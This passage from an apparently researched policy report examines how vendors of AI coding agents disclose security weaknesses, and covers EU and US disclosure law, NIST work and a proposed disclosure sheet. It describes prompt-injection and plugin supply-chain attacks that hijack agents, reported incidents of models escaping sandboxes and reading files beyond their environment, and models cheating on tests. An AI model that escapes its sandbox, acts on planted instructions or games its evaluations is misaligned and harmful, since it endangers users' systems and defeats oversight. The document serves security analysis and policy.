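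In the GhostApproval case, Wiz noticed that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 on show the real file and warn the user. Anthropic at first declined to say whether the report had prompted this. On 7 July it told Wiz that the refusal had been an automatic reply, and that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Perhaps the early warning didn't cover every case. Neither company explains the discrepancy, so customers can't tell from their accounts which versions between 2.1.32 and 2.1.173 gave adequate warning.

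Anthropic also described the warning as "proactive security hardening", which shows that a company can consider a risk worth reducing while denying that it is a vulnerability. A vendor that doesn't class a risk as a vulnerability is unlikely to pay a bounty, request a CVE number or alert customers. Customers need to know about the behaviour whatever the vendor calls it, so a vendor that rejects a report should still tell them about it. If Anthropic thinks that trusting a folder means accepting this kind of risk, it can say so in the trust dialog and in its documentation.

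### What vendors disclose unprompted

Vendors report some problems themselves. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that an outside tester saw the model read files beyond its environment. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* that OpenAI disclosed the July breach.

These disclosures are valuable because outsiders rarely see what happens in a developer's tests. They also show that a boundary can fail even when no attacker has planted instructions. OpenAI's disclosure may not have been entirely voluntary, since Hugging Face was the victim and could have spoken publicly itself.

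Neither incident necessarily shows how a released product behaves, because internal tests may use unreleased models, unusual permissions or a different harness. To tell whether the same thing could happen in Codex on a laptop, a customer would need to know which boundary failed and whether Codex uses it too.

Vendors also disclose past weaknesses in less obvious places. For example, a note in Anthropic's sandbox documentation mentions an old weakness in how Claude Code handled retries outside the sandbox. Users of older versions need to know about it, but only those who read the documentation closely will find it, whereas an advisory would reach more people.

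A company that voluntarily describes its failures gives critics material that a silent competitor doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have published incidents like these, but that is weak evidence that their agents cross boundaries more often than those of companies that have published none.

### What a count of advisories measures

Counting CVE numbers is an unreliable way to compare the security of products. All six products in GhostApproval had versions of the same weakness. Amazon and Cursor each received a CVE number. Augment would look like the safest of the three because it had none, although it edited files without asking and hadn't released a fix.

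The count can also include behaviour that the vendor doesn't consider a vulnerability. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* discusses two CVE numbers for Claude Code whose reports Anthropic had closed as "Informative", the same status it gave GhostApproval. Anthropic had compared the behaviour to an existing feature of Git. Phoenix Security accepts the comparison but replies that the Git feature has led to seven CVE numbers since 2020, and that Git added protections after each one.

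AIR considers Plugin4Shell a high-severity flaw in four of the most popular coding agents, but Digital Matters found no CVE number or vendor advisory for it. The flaw therefore adds nothing to any product's CVE count, and someone who searched only the public catalogue would miss it.

The number of reports about a product also depends on how much attention researchers give it. Cursor and Codex each appear in three of the four reports, which may mean that they are weaker than other products or just that researchers think they are worth testing. An agent with few users might have the same flaws and no reports. Researchers also find more flaws when they can read the code. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally shipped a file from which anyone could reconstruct more than 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source, and Phoenix Security says the reconstruction had 50,000 stars on GitHub in under two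 hours. A rise in reports about Claude Code after that date could be due to more people reading its code.

The finders have their own interests too. All four companies sell products that address the kind of problem they describe:

- Wiz ends its report by explaining how its monitoring software detects the attack.
- Cohen and colleagues describe how Pillar's product watches the files an agent writes.
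- AIR states that customers of its own marketplace and filter weren't affected.
- Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, and KIberblick calls its report partly advertising.

SecurityWeek also notes that Google, one of the six vendors Wiz judged, owns Wiz. Wiz says that Google "engaged constructively". Wiz shows no clear sign of favouritism, since it rated the Antigravity flaw critical and gave Amazon and Cursor similar credit for their fixes. But Wiz's own account of the dispute doesn't mention the relationship, which readers should know about.

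A finder's commercial motives are more likely to affect the emphasis of a report than its basic facts. A vendor has no reason to patch an imaginary flaw, so each fix is good evidence that the finder was right about the weakness. Finders' larger claims deserve more caution. AIR calls the flaw it found, Plugin4Shell, "zero-click" and says it left millions of agents vulnerable. The victim doesn't have to do anything at the time of the attack, but the attacker must first control the repository of a plugin the victim uses. AIR doesn't show that attackers could do this for millions of people. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, although the same page describes AIR's earlier finding of 925 hijackable add-ons used by 134,000 agents.

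A demonstration proves that a protection can fail under the conditions the researchers chose. It doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed against an ordinary user or how many attackers are trying. The outcome can also depend on which model is used, as KIberblick reports for the Cursor browser attack. Security companies have little reason to publish a test in which every product blocked the attack, so the four reports can't be used to estimate how often these protections work.

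A buyer learns more from the details of each published vulnerability than from the total count. An entry that gives the report date, the corrected version and a clear description of what failed suggests that the vendor has a working process, and it lets customers check their own installations. A product with no entries may be secure, or its vendor may fix flaws without announcing them. The buyer can ask the vendor which security fixes it released in the past year without an advisory, and which reports it closed as outside its threat model.

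## Disclosure duties in current law

As of December 2026, none of the main EU and US laws on AI or product security requires vendors of agents that run code to publish how their sandboxes work, how often prompt injection succeeds or which flaws they have fixed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest. Since September 2026 it has required vendors to report attacks to the authorities and warn affected users, and from December 2027 it will also require them to publish the vulnerabilities they fix.

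| Law | Attaches to | Who gets the information | Prompt injection and permissions | A company building on another's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules (since 11 September 2026) | Product | Authorities and affected users | Yes, after a real attack or severe incident | Covered |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other rules (from 11 December 2027) | Product | Users and the public get part, authorities can demand the rest | Yes, though it names neither | Covered |
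| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since 2 August 2025) | Model | Mostly the regulator and companies that build on the model | Only as part of a systemic risk | Covered only if it significantly modifies the model |
| California's SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Model | The public gets frameworks and reports, the state gets incidents | Only as part of a catastrophic risk | Not covered unless it trains a frontier model itself |
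| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims and conduct | Nobody automatically | Yes, if the vendor makes claims about them | Covered |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024 for hardware and software that connects to a device or network. The law covers software that people install but generally not services they use only through a browser, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of official guidance from July 2026. The terminal versions of Claude Code and Codex therefore seem to be covered, while a coding agent that exists only as a website may not be.

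Free and open-source software can still fall under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that free software can count as commercial if the supplier uses it to make money from other services. That probably describes Codex, whose open-source harness brings customers to OpenAI's paid models.

The reporting rules cover actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it". Severe incidents include those that lead to malicious code running on a user's systems. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. These go to a national incident-response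 team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The vendor must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users.

A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger these rules, because no malicious actor is involved. A vendor could therefore fix a flaw like those in GhostApproval or Plugin4Shell without telling anyone. Vendors may also never learn of real attacks on an agent that runs on a customer's laptop, because the logs may stay there. But the rules still apply after a vendor stops supporting a product. If attackers exploited the plugin flaw that Google has decided not to fix in Gemini CLI, Google would have to report it and warn affected users, assuming the product is in scope.

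Enforcement may be weak at first. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the reporting rules. But the article on fines isn't among the parts that apply early, so on a literal reading it takes effect only in December 2027.

From then on, once a security update is available, the vendor will have to publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity, the products affected and what users should do. In justified cases, it may delay this until users have had a chance to install the update. This rule should prevent unannounced fixes like Anthropic's plugin fix and Cursor's browser fix. Vendors will also have to tell users about the product's security properties and about foreseeable uses, including misuse, that could create significant risks.

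The vendor's risk assessment and test reports will go into a technical file, which authorities can demand but the public can't. Most vendors will assess their own compliance, because coding agents aren't on the list of products that face stricter procedures. Browsers are on the list, but just including one in an agent doesn't put the agent on it. A CE mark on a coding agent will usually mean that the vendor has declared its own product compliant.

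The Act doesn't mention prompt injection, but it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include prompt injection. *AI in every product*, by the law firm CMS, places the weakness in how a product integrates a model rather than in the model itself, which would make it the product maker's responsibility. Products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, but prompt injection may never be fully fixable. The requirement depends on a risk assessment, and Orrick notes that some risk can remain if the vendor has sufficiently addressed it. How much risk is acceptable for an agent is unsettled. The Commission may issue guidance on how this law fits with the AI Act.

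The risk assessment could also weaken a vendor's argument that a flaw is outside its threat model. The vendor has to consider reasonably foreseeable use and can't rely on its own tolerance for risk. Foreseeable use includes developers opening strangers' repositories and clicking through trust prompts, so the vendor would find it harder to dismiss the resulting attacks just because the user clicked "trust".

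Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the new requirements, except reporting, unless the vendor substantially modifies them afterwards. Routine updates don't usually count as substantial modifications, but an update that adds externally reachable interfaces the original risk assessment didn't foresee would, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Coding agents gain features so quickly that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

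### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the model's provider, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. Providers must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

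The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety chapter focuses on four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but they need to publish summaries only if doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk. An injection that steals one customer's passwords would normally be much too small to count as a systemic risk.

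The Act also has rules for finished AI systems, but they add little to what vendors must disclose about the security of agents that run code. Its cybersecurity requirements apply to high-risk systems, and general coding isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* confirms that the rules won't apply even to listed uses until December 2027 at the earliest. The transparency duties that began in August cover matters such as telling people that they are dealing with AI.

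### California's frontier AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers to publish more than the AI Act does but covers a narrower set of risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train such models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report summarizing their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

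A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do something the law specifies, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A hijacked agent that wipes one company's database falls far short of the damage threshold. The developer can put the required information in a system card, so a card can satisfy the law without mentioning sandboxes or approval prompts. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

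Developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. To count as critical, an incident must involve death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July therefore doesn't automatically qualify. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office will produce an anonymized annual summary.

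Under SB 53, developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

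New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft bill in Congress would override state rules on AI model development for three years, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced it.

### Deceptive security claims in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision, even if the vendor didn't intend to mislead them. The law covers any claim about an agent, whoever made the model, but it doesn't require vendors to make any.

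The closest precedent for a coding agent is the FTC's case against Zoom. The FTC alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could let it access customers' meetings. Zoom settled, so no court ruled on the claim. The final order of 2021 required a security programme with regular outside assessments but imposed no fine. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), which concerned a hotel group whose systems hackers had broken into three times, a federal appeals court ruled that the FTC can treat poor data security as an unfair practice.

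The Zoom case suggests how the FTC might view the claim in Anthropic's May 2026 documentation that a sandbox "ensures your system remains secure". Much would depend on how a reasonable buyer would understand the whole page, including the warnings further down. A vendor that said nothing about its sandbox would be much harder to accuse of deception. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, so the law does more to correct bad claims than to deter them.

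### A small vendor with a licensed model

Suppose a French company with 20 employees sells a coding agent that customers in the EU and California download. The agent sends its requests to a model run by a large American developer. The company licenses the model and hasn't modified it.

The AI Act's model rules don't apply to the French company. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, with a third of the original training compute as a rough threshold. SB 53 doesn't apply either, because the company hasn't trained a frontier model. The American developer has to publish its report on catastrophic risk, but the report needn't cover the French company's harness, which could make the model much safer or more dangerous.

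| Information about the small company's agent | December 2026 | From 11 December 2027, if the new rules cover the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default permissions and what runs outside the sandbox | Voluntary | Users must get information on security properties, with no set level of detail |
| Risk of prompt injection | Voluntary | Users must get a warning if it could foreseeably cause significant risk |
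| Attack success rates | Voluntary | Any compliance test reports go in a file for authorities |
| A flaw that researchers found and the company fixed | Voluntary | Public notice |
| A flaw that attackers exploited | Report to authorities and warn affected users | The same, with public notice after a fix |

Only the last row contains a duty that applies today, and that duty doesn't require the company to inform the general public. Because the company is small, the Act exempts it from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

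The company's dependence on another firm's model is a bigger problem. The Cyber Resilience Act covers remote processing only if the manufacturer designed it or had it designed under its responsibility. Anthropic's model service therefore seems to be part of the product when it powers Claude Code, but not when an independent company licenses it for a rival agent. The French company would be responsible for the agent's resistance to prompt injection but could not retrain the model. It could instead tighten the sandbox, add an automated reviewer or switch models. CMS warns that a provider's update can change a product's security "overnight", and the company might not find out until it repeats its tests.

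The AI Act helps somewhat by requiring the developer to give the company documentation about the model. If the developer doesn't, the company can complain through a channel for downstream developers, described in GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*. The Commission treats such complaints as confidential, and nobody has to share the documentation with the agent's customers.

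### How much to leave to vendors

The best argument for voluntary disclosure is that nobody yet knows how to measure an agent's security well. Claude Opus 4.6 completely resisted one version of Gray Swan's automated attacker but did badly against a stronger one, so a law prescribing the older test would have produced reassuring but nearly worthless figures. Anthropic was free to adopt a harder test that made its own models look worse, while a company meeting only a legal minimum might have kept the easier one. AEI supports mandatory transparency but also warns that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

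California's legislature explicitly wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a 20-person company can't afford to have experts attack each release for months. Detailed disclosures could also help attackers, although this is a stronger reason to withhold working attacks than to withhold default settings.

Vendors have been free to disclose voluntarily, but most have disclosed little. More than half of the safety fields in the AI Agent Index are empty. California's legislature found that major developers had voluntarily made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient. Under US law, a false claim is also riskier than no claim, which gives vendors a reason to stay silent. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that governments need evidence to write good rules,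 but that waiting for it may leave the public exposed. The report describes mandatory disclosure as a way to get that evidence without first deciding what else companies must do.

The case for requiring disclosure by law is strongest for facts that a vendor already knows, such as the default settings, which tools run outside the sandbox and which vulnerabilities it has fixed. Even a small company can publish these at little expense and without an agreed test. The case is weaker for attack success rates, since any test written into law could be out of date within months.

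## What standards and proposals ask agent vendors to disclose

No US standard yet specifies what makers of coding agents should disclose to buyers or how they should present it. NIST has collected advice on agent security during 2026, but most of the guidance it has issued covers other topics. Outside groups have made more specific proposals. Some call for vendors to publish facts, and others call for them to run tests or let other people test. A vendor could do any one of these without the others.

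### The January request

NIST published its request for information on 8 January and took comments until 9 March. The request covered agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, including any agent that edits files or runs commands. NIST grouped its questions under five topics: threats, security practices, ways to assess an agent's security, limits on where agents operate, and priorities for policy and research.

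NIST's questions about disclosure are under the third topic. In question 3(b), it asked what information would help someone assess a particular agent. In 3(c), it asked what model developers should tell companies that build agents on their models, and which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public. In 3(d), it asked about the current state of documentation for users.

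NIST told respondents with little time to concentrate on nine questions, including 3(b) but not 3(c) or 3(d), and many respondents seem to have done so. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) indexed the filings by question for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They list only six filings that specifically address 3(d), from Autodesk, Databricks, Lasso Security, PwC, Splunk and Twilio. Other filings cover the third topic as a whole and may also address 3(d).

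According to the same index, Google's filing is mainly about the first two topics, OpenAI's addresses only 3(a) and 3(b), and Anthropic's addresses nothing under the third topic. These companies make the three best-known coding agents, and apparently none of them addressed the question of what they should tell their users.

NIST also set aside the risks that agents share with ordinary software, so it could focus on those that come from the model. The division makes sense because NIST has other guidance for ordinary software, but it doesn't match how coding agents have failed. A disclosure format that covered only the risks in NIST's request would leave out GhostApproval and Plugin4Shell, because both were faults in the harness.

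### What commenters agreed and disagreed about

In May, NIST published its summary of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary, commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats is holding back adoption. They also agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to give practical guidance, help organizations share information and promote standards.

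Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the most common position in the more than 80 substantive comments was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of writing a new one. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who held this view. Commenters ranked prompt injection as the main threat. Several, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, argued that a model's own resistance isn't enough and that every agent needs at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Two think tanks cited research in which adaptive attackers got past defences more than 90% of the time.

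If those commenters are right, a buyer should look at the sandbox, the permission rules and the agent's access to credentials before the attack success rate. Vendors can also describe the first three without running any tests.

The clearest disagreement was about whether requirements should be mandatory. Trade associations wanted voluntary guidance that doesn't prescribe particular measures. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, asked for "a deliberate, risk-based approach". According to Cybersecurity Dive, industry groups also wanted NIST to publish reference implementations, working examples that others can copy. Two policy organizations wanted binding requirements, though one would apply most of its requirements only to products the federal government buys.

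In their comments, Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that existing federal definitions of "incident" don't fit cases where an agent has permission to act and then causes harm. Vendors need to know what counts as an incident to report incidents consistently.

### What NIST has issued since

In February, before the comments closed, NIST launched a wider programme to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised guidelines and other results "in the months ahead" in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Most relevant to buyers, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) mentions security evaluations that would inform "consumer comparison". The Gray Swan competition, in which CAISI took part, is a step towards such comparison, but it compared models, not products.

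NIST's newer documents use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to do so. A NIST document about "SI agents" may therefore be about ordinary AI agents.

Most commenters prefer an approach that depends on a NIST project, which has moved slowly. NIST maintains a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October, still lists overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. The only overlay draft on the page is an outline for predictive AI. Even a finished overlay would mainly tell an organization how to protect its systems, not what a vendor should publish.

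*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers reporting to outsiders more directly. Its ten voluntary practices include notifying the government of incidents, sharing information publicly, and working with independent auditors and evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

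The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the three agencies say that companies deploying such agents may use them too. They cover only incidents in which an agent does something significant that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to do, and the agencies count a prompt injection as an instruction. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox without being told to would therefore qualify, but a coding agent that sends a customer's passwords to an attacker because of a planted instruction would not. The new advice to disclose incidents publicly doesn't apply to the second case, though ordinary guidance on cybersecurity incidents may.

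NIST has also worked on incidents more generally. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May event with more than 400 participants. It lists information sharing and the division of responsibility between model developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. In late October, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second in a series of blog posts.

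In a November draft, NIST (2026) proposes a common vocabulary for attacks on agents, classifying them partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A disclosure format could use this vocabulary to describe the attackers in vendors' tests. Vendors currently describe them in their own words, so a buyer can't easily tell whether two "adaptive" attackers had the same advantages. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December.

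### Publishing facts, running tests and letting others test

The two policy organizations with binding proposals have different concerns. The Future of Life Institute works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, and its *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) argues that agents should be treated as untrusted until someone shows otherwise. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026), written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, is concerned mainly with foreign attacks on federal agencies.

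| What the vendor does | Proposal | Who proposes it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes or reports facts | A list of the agent's components, with origins, versions and known vulnerabilities | Future of Life Institute | Mandatory |
| Publishes or reports facts | A similar list for federal buyers | Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Condition of sale |
| Publishes or reports facts | Incident reports above a threshold of capability or scale | Future of Life Institute | Mandatory |
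| Runs tests | Tests with the real harness, tools and data sources | Future of Life Institute | Proposed for NIST's guidelines |
| Runs tests, or has them run | Tests at first approval and after significant changes | Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Required for federal use |
| Lets others test | Risk assessment by people with no commercial interest in the product | Future of Life Institute | Proposed for NIST's guidelines |
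| Lets others test | A national testing centre and bug bounties | Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Government programme |

Both organizations call the component list an "AI bill of materials", after the ingredient lists that some federal contracts already require for software. Such a list could fill gaps in what customers know, such as which isolation engine a vendor's cloud uses, how old that engine is, and which model answers when a Fable model hands over a request. But it wouldn't show how the vendor has configured the parts. The entries for Claude Code and Codex would both include Seatbelt and bubblewrap, although only one of the products turns its sandbox on by default.

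Mallah asks for much more realistic tests than those vendors publish. The test environment should copy the production environment, and testers should try prompt injection through every source of data the agent will read. Mallah also considers results invalid unless testers have safeguards against models cheating, for instance by looking up the answers. Anthropic's coding test falls short of the standard for copying production, because it leaves out auto mode and doesn't name the harness.

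Neither organization asks vendors to publish attack success rates. A vendor could run every test in both proposals and comply without publishing the results. The results would help the vendor fix its product and might help a federal agency decide whether to buy it, but other customers would not see them.

Independent testing has a similar gap, because a vendor can satisfy a requirement to let others test while keeping control of publication. Under Mallah's standard, the buyer would also have to ask whether a testing company is free of commercial interest if the vendor pays it or it hopes to work for the vendor again.

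The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published a list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025. Siskind and colleagues want federal buyers to require one of the list's principles, "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as its task needs. Buyers can't apply this principle without knowing how much autonomy a product has by default, so the list gives vendors a reason to publish their defaults, although it isn't a disclosure form.

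In their filings, Google proposed shared benchmarks specific to agents, and Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a shared catalogue of AI vulnerabilities similar to the CVE system. Such a catalogue might include flaws like Plugin4Shell, which never received a CVE number, but only if vendors or researchers submitted them.

The AI Agent Index researchers also sent NIST a comment, along with their paper. Their survey comes closest to a form that vendors could fill in, since it has fields for a system card about the agent itself, a description of its sandbox, and the results of internal and outside tests. Its main weakness as a form is that almost any text can fill a field, so a useful version would need narrower questions.

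### A disclosure sheet for Claude Code and Codex

The sheet below combines the items in these proposals with the test conditions a buyer needs to interpret a success rate. The answers come from the vendor documents, tests and vulnerability reports discussed in earlier sections. "Blank" means the answer isn't in any of these sources, though it may exist elsewhere.

| Item | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
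| Date of documentation | October and November 2026 | June to September 2026 |
| Product version in the attack test | Blank | Blank |
| Models that may answer | The chosen model; for Fable models, Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests | The chosen model; any fallback: blank |
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On, with no network access for commands |
| Who approves risky actions at first start | An automated reviewer, in most interactive sessions | The user |
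| What runs outside the sandbox | File and web tools, hooks, MCP servers, excluded commands, some retries | Connectors, MCP servers, browser and desktop control, approved requests, commands allowed by rule |
| If the sandbox can't start | Commands run without it | macOS: command refused. Linux: warning and fallback paths |
| Isolation in the cloud | Virtual machine; engine version: blank | Container; engine version: blank |
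| What the attack test covered | Whether the model followed planted instructions in 40 coding scenarios; harness: blank | Whether the reviewer allowed unsafe actions; whole product: blank |
| Attacker | Automated; trained on the same scenarios but not against the tested model | Synthetic cases; whether they adapted: blank |
| Attempts | 200 per scenario | Blank |
| Safeguards in the test | Probes, without the automated reviewer; sandbox: blank | Automated reviewer |
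| Result | Fable 5.1, September: 12.80% of attempts and 36 of 40 scenarios | April: 0.7% of unsafe actions in three attack categories, 9.8% in all categories |
| Harmless actions blocked | Reviewer: 0.4%; probes: blank | Reviewer: 0.9% |
| Outside test and its terms | Trajectory Labs; Anthropic commissioned it and reported the results; other terms: blank | The AI Agent Index records outside testing; terms: blank |
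| Time to fix reported flaws | Plugin flaw: about two weeks; overall: blank | Browser flaw: still open after 94 days; overall: blank |
| Security fixes without an advisory | At least one in 2026; full list: blank | At least one in 2026; full list: blank |

Most of the blanks are in the rows about tests and fixes. Both vendors describe their settings well, so a buyer could fill in the first half of the sheet from their documentation, though it would take a lot of reading.

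The rows on defaults and tests also show that neither vendor's main figure for prompt injection in coding describes the product as most people first use it. A buyer who saw only the two percentages could not tell. Anthropic's coding test left out the automated reviewer that new Claude Code users normally start with. OpenAI's figure measures how well its automated reviewer works, but new Codex users start without it.

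The vendors must already know many of the missing answers, such as the name of the harness, the number of test cases and the version of the cloud engine. Other answers would require new tests, in which OpenAI attacks Codex as a whole, with its sandbox and approval prompts in place, and Anthropic runs its stronger attacker against auto mode.

The row on fix times is the least fair to vendors because it relies on the few flaws that outside researchers chose to publish, so a single slow fix can make a company look worse than it is. Only the vendor can disclose how many reports it received, how many it accepted and its median time to a fix. The sheet would also need a count of rejected reports, since a vendor could otherwise lower its median by declaring difficult flaws outside its threat model.

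The sheet also goes out of date quickly. The September figure for Claude Code already describes the model before Fable 5.2.

### Objections to a standard format

NIST raised the possibility that disclosure could help attackers. The risk is small for most rows of the sheet, because anyone can install either product and see whether the sandbox is on, and Codex's harness is open source. The sheet also has no field for the text of attacks.

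The objection is stronger for disclosing a cloud engine's version, because a vendor that is behind on updates would show attackers which published flaws still work. The vendor could instead promise to install engine fixes within a set time and let an auditor check that it does. NIST also asked how vendors and their business partners could secure the disclosures they share with each other, which suggests a second, confidential sheet for customers who need more detail. Large customers could probably negotiate for one, but a small company might have to rely on the public sheet.

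Frequent releases are a harder problem. Claude Code's version number went from 2.1.32 in early February to at least 2.1.285 by late November, or about six new numbers a week, and nobody could test each of those releases thoroughly. Mallah argues that NIST's own guidelines will also fall behind if NIST writes them for today's systems, describing "a past state of the world" by the time they take effect. Mallah wants NIST to allow for where capabilities are heading.

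A vendor can handle this by treating the sheet's two halves differently. Default settings are part of the software, so the vendor could update those rows with each release with little effort. Test results need the date and version of the product tested, and a new test when something important changes. Siskind and colleagues propose retesting after significant model updates and configuration changes. Including configuration changes matters because Claude Code's move to auto mode in August changed who approved users' actions without requiring a new model. Someone would still have to decide which changes are significant, and a vendor facing an expensive test would be tempted to count few of them.

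A disclosure format can require a vendor to describe the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards, and to state whether the developer had seen the scenarios or trained on similar attacks, without prescribing a benchmark. Vendors could train against a fixed benchmark, and a good score on it could then mean as little as Opus 4.6's zero against Gray Swan's older attacker. If the format leaves the choice of test open, a vendor could switch to a harder one, and buyers would know that the old and new scores weren't comparable. However, products tested in different ways would remain hard to compare. A shared test with hidden scenarios that change regularly would help, and the national testing centre that Siskind and colleagues propose could run one.

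Vendors can also game the form by answering several questions with a link to the same system card. The sheet makes this harder because it asks for a number or a setting instead of any relevant document, though a vendor could still choose its easiest test. Requiring tests to use the default configuration would remove the most obvious way to pick an easy one.

Small vendors have the best reason to object. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, only ACT, an association of app developers, directly warned that guidance written for huge companies would shut out small ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam agree that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms, but they don't think large companies are about to capture the process, because the market has many layers and no firm dominates all of them. They worry more that a standard will favour one technical design and force everyone else to build around it.

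The wording of a disclosure sheet can avoid some of that danger. A row for the files a command can reach is neutral between containers, virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes, unlike a row for the brand of virtual machine. The row for files would also suit agents that can't run commands, since their vendors could write "none".

Some rows cost much more to fill in than others. The 20-person French company in the previous section could fill in the defaults and exceptions cheaply. For tests it couldn't afford, it could write "not tested", which is more useful to a buyer than a blank. It could also ask its model supplier for test results, the kind of information NIST asked about in question 3(c). Customers may well prefer a competitor that reports a number in that row, so a small vendor could lose sales even if its product is just as safe.

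A voluntary format wouldn't fully protect small vendors either. Wallsten and Oh Lam write that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect," because courts can use a NIST standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers can require suppliers to follow it. If NIST publishes a format, it should therefore decide from the start whether small companies may answer "not tested."
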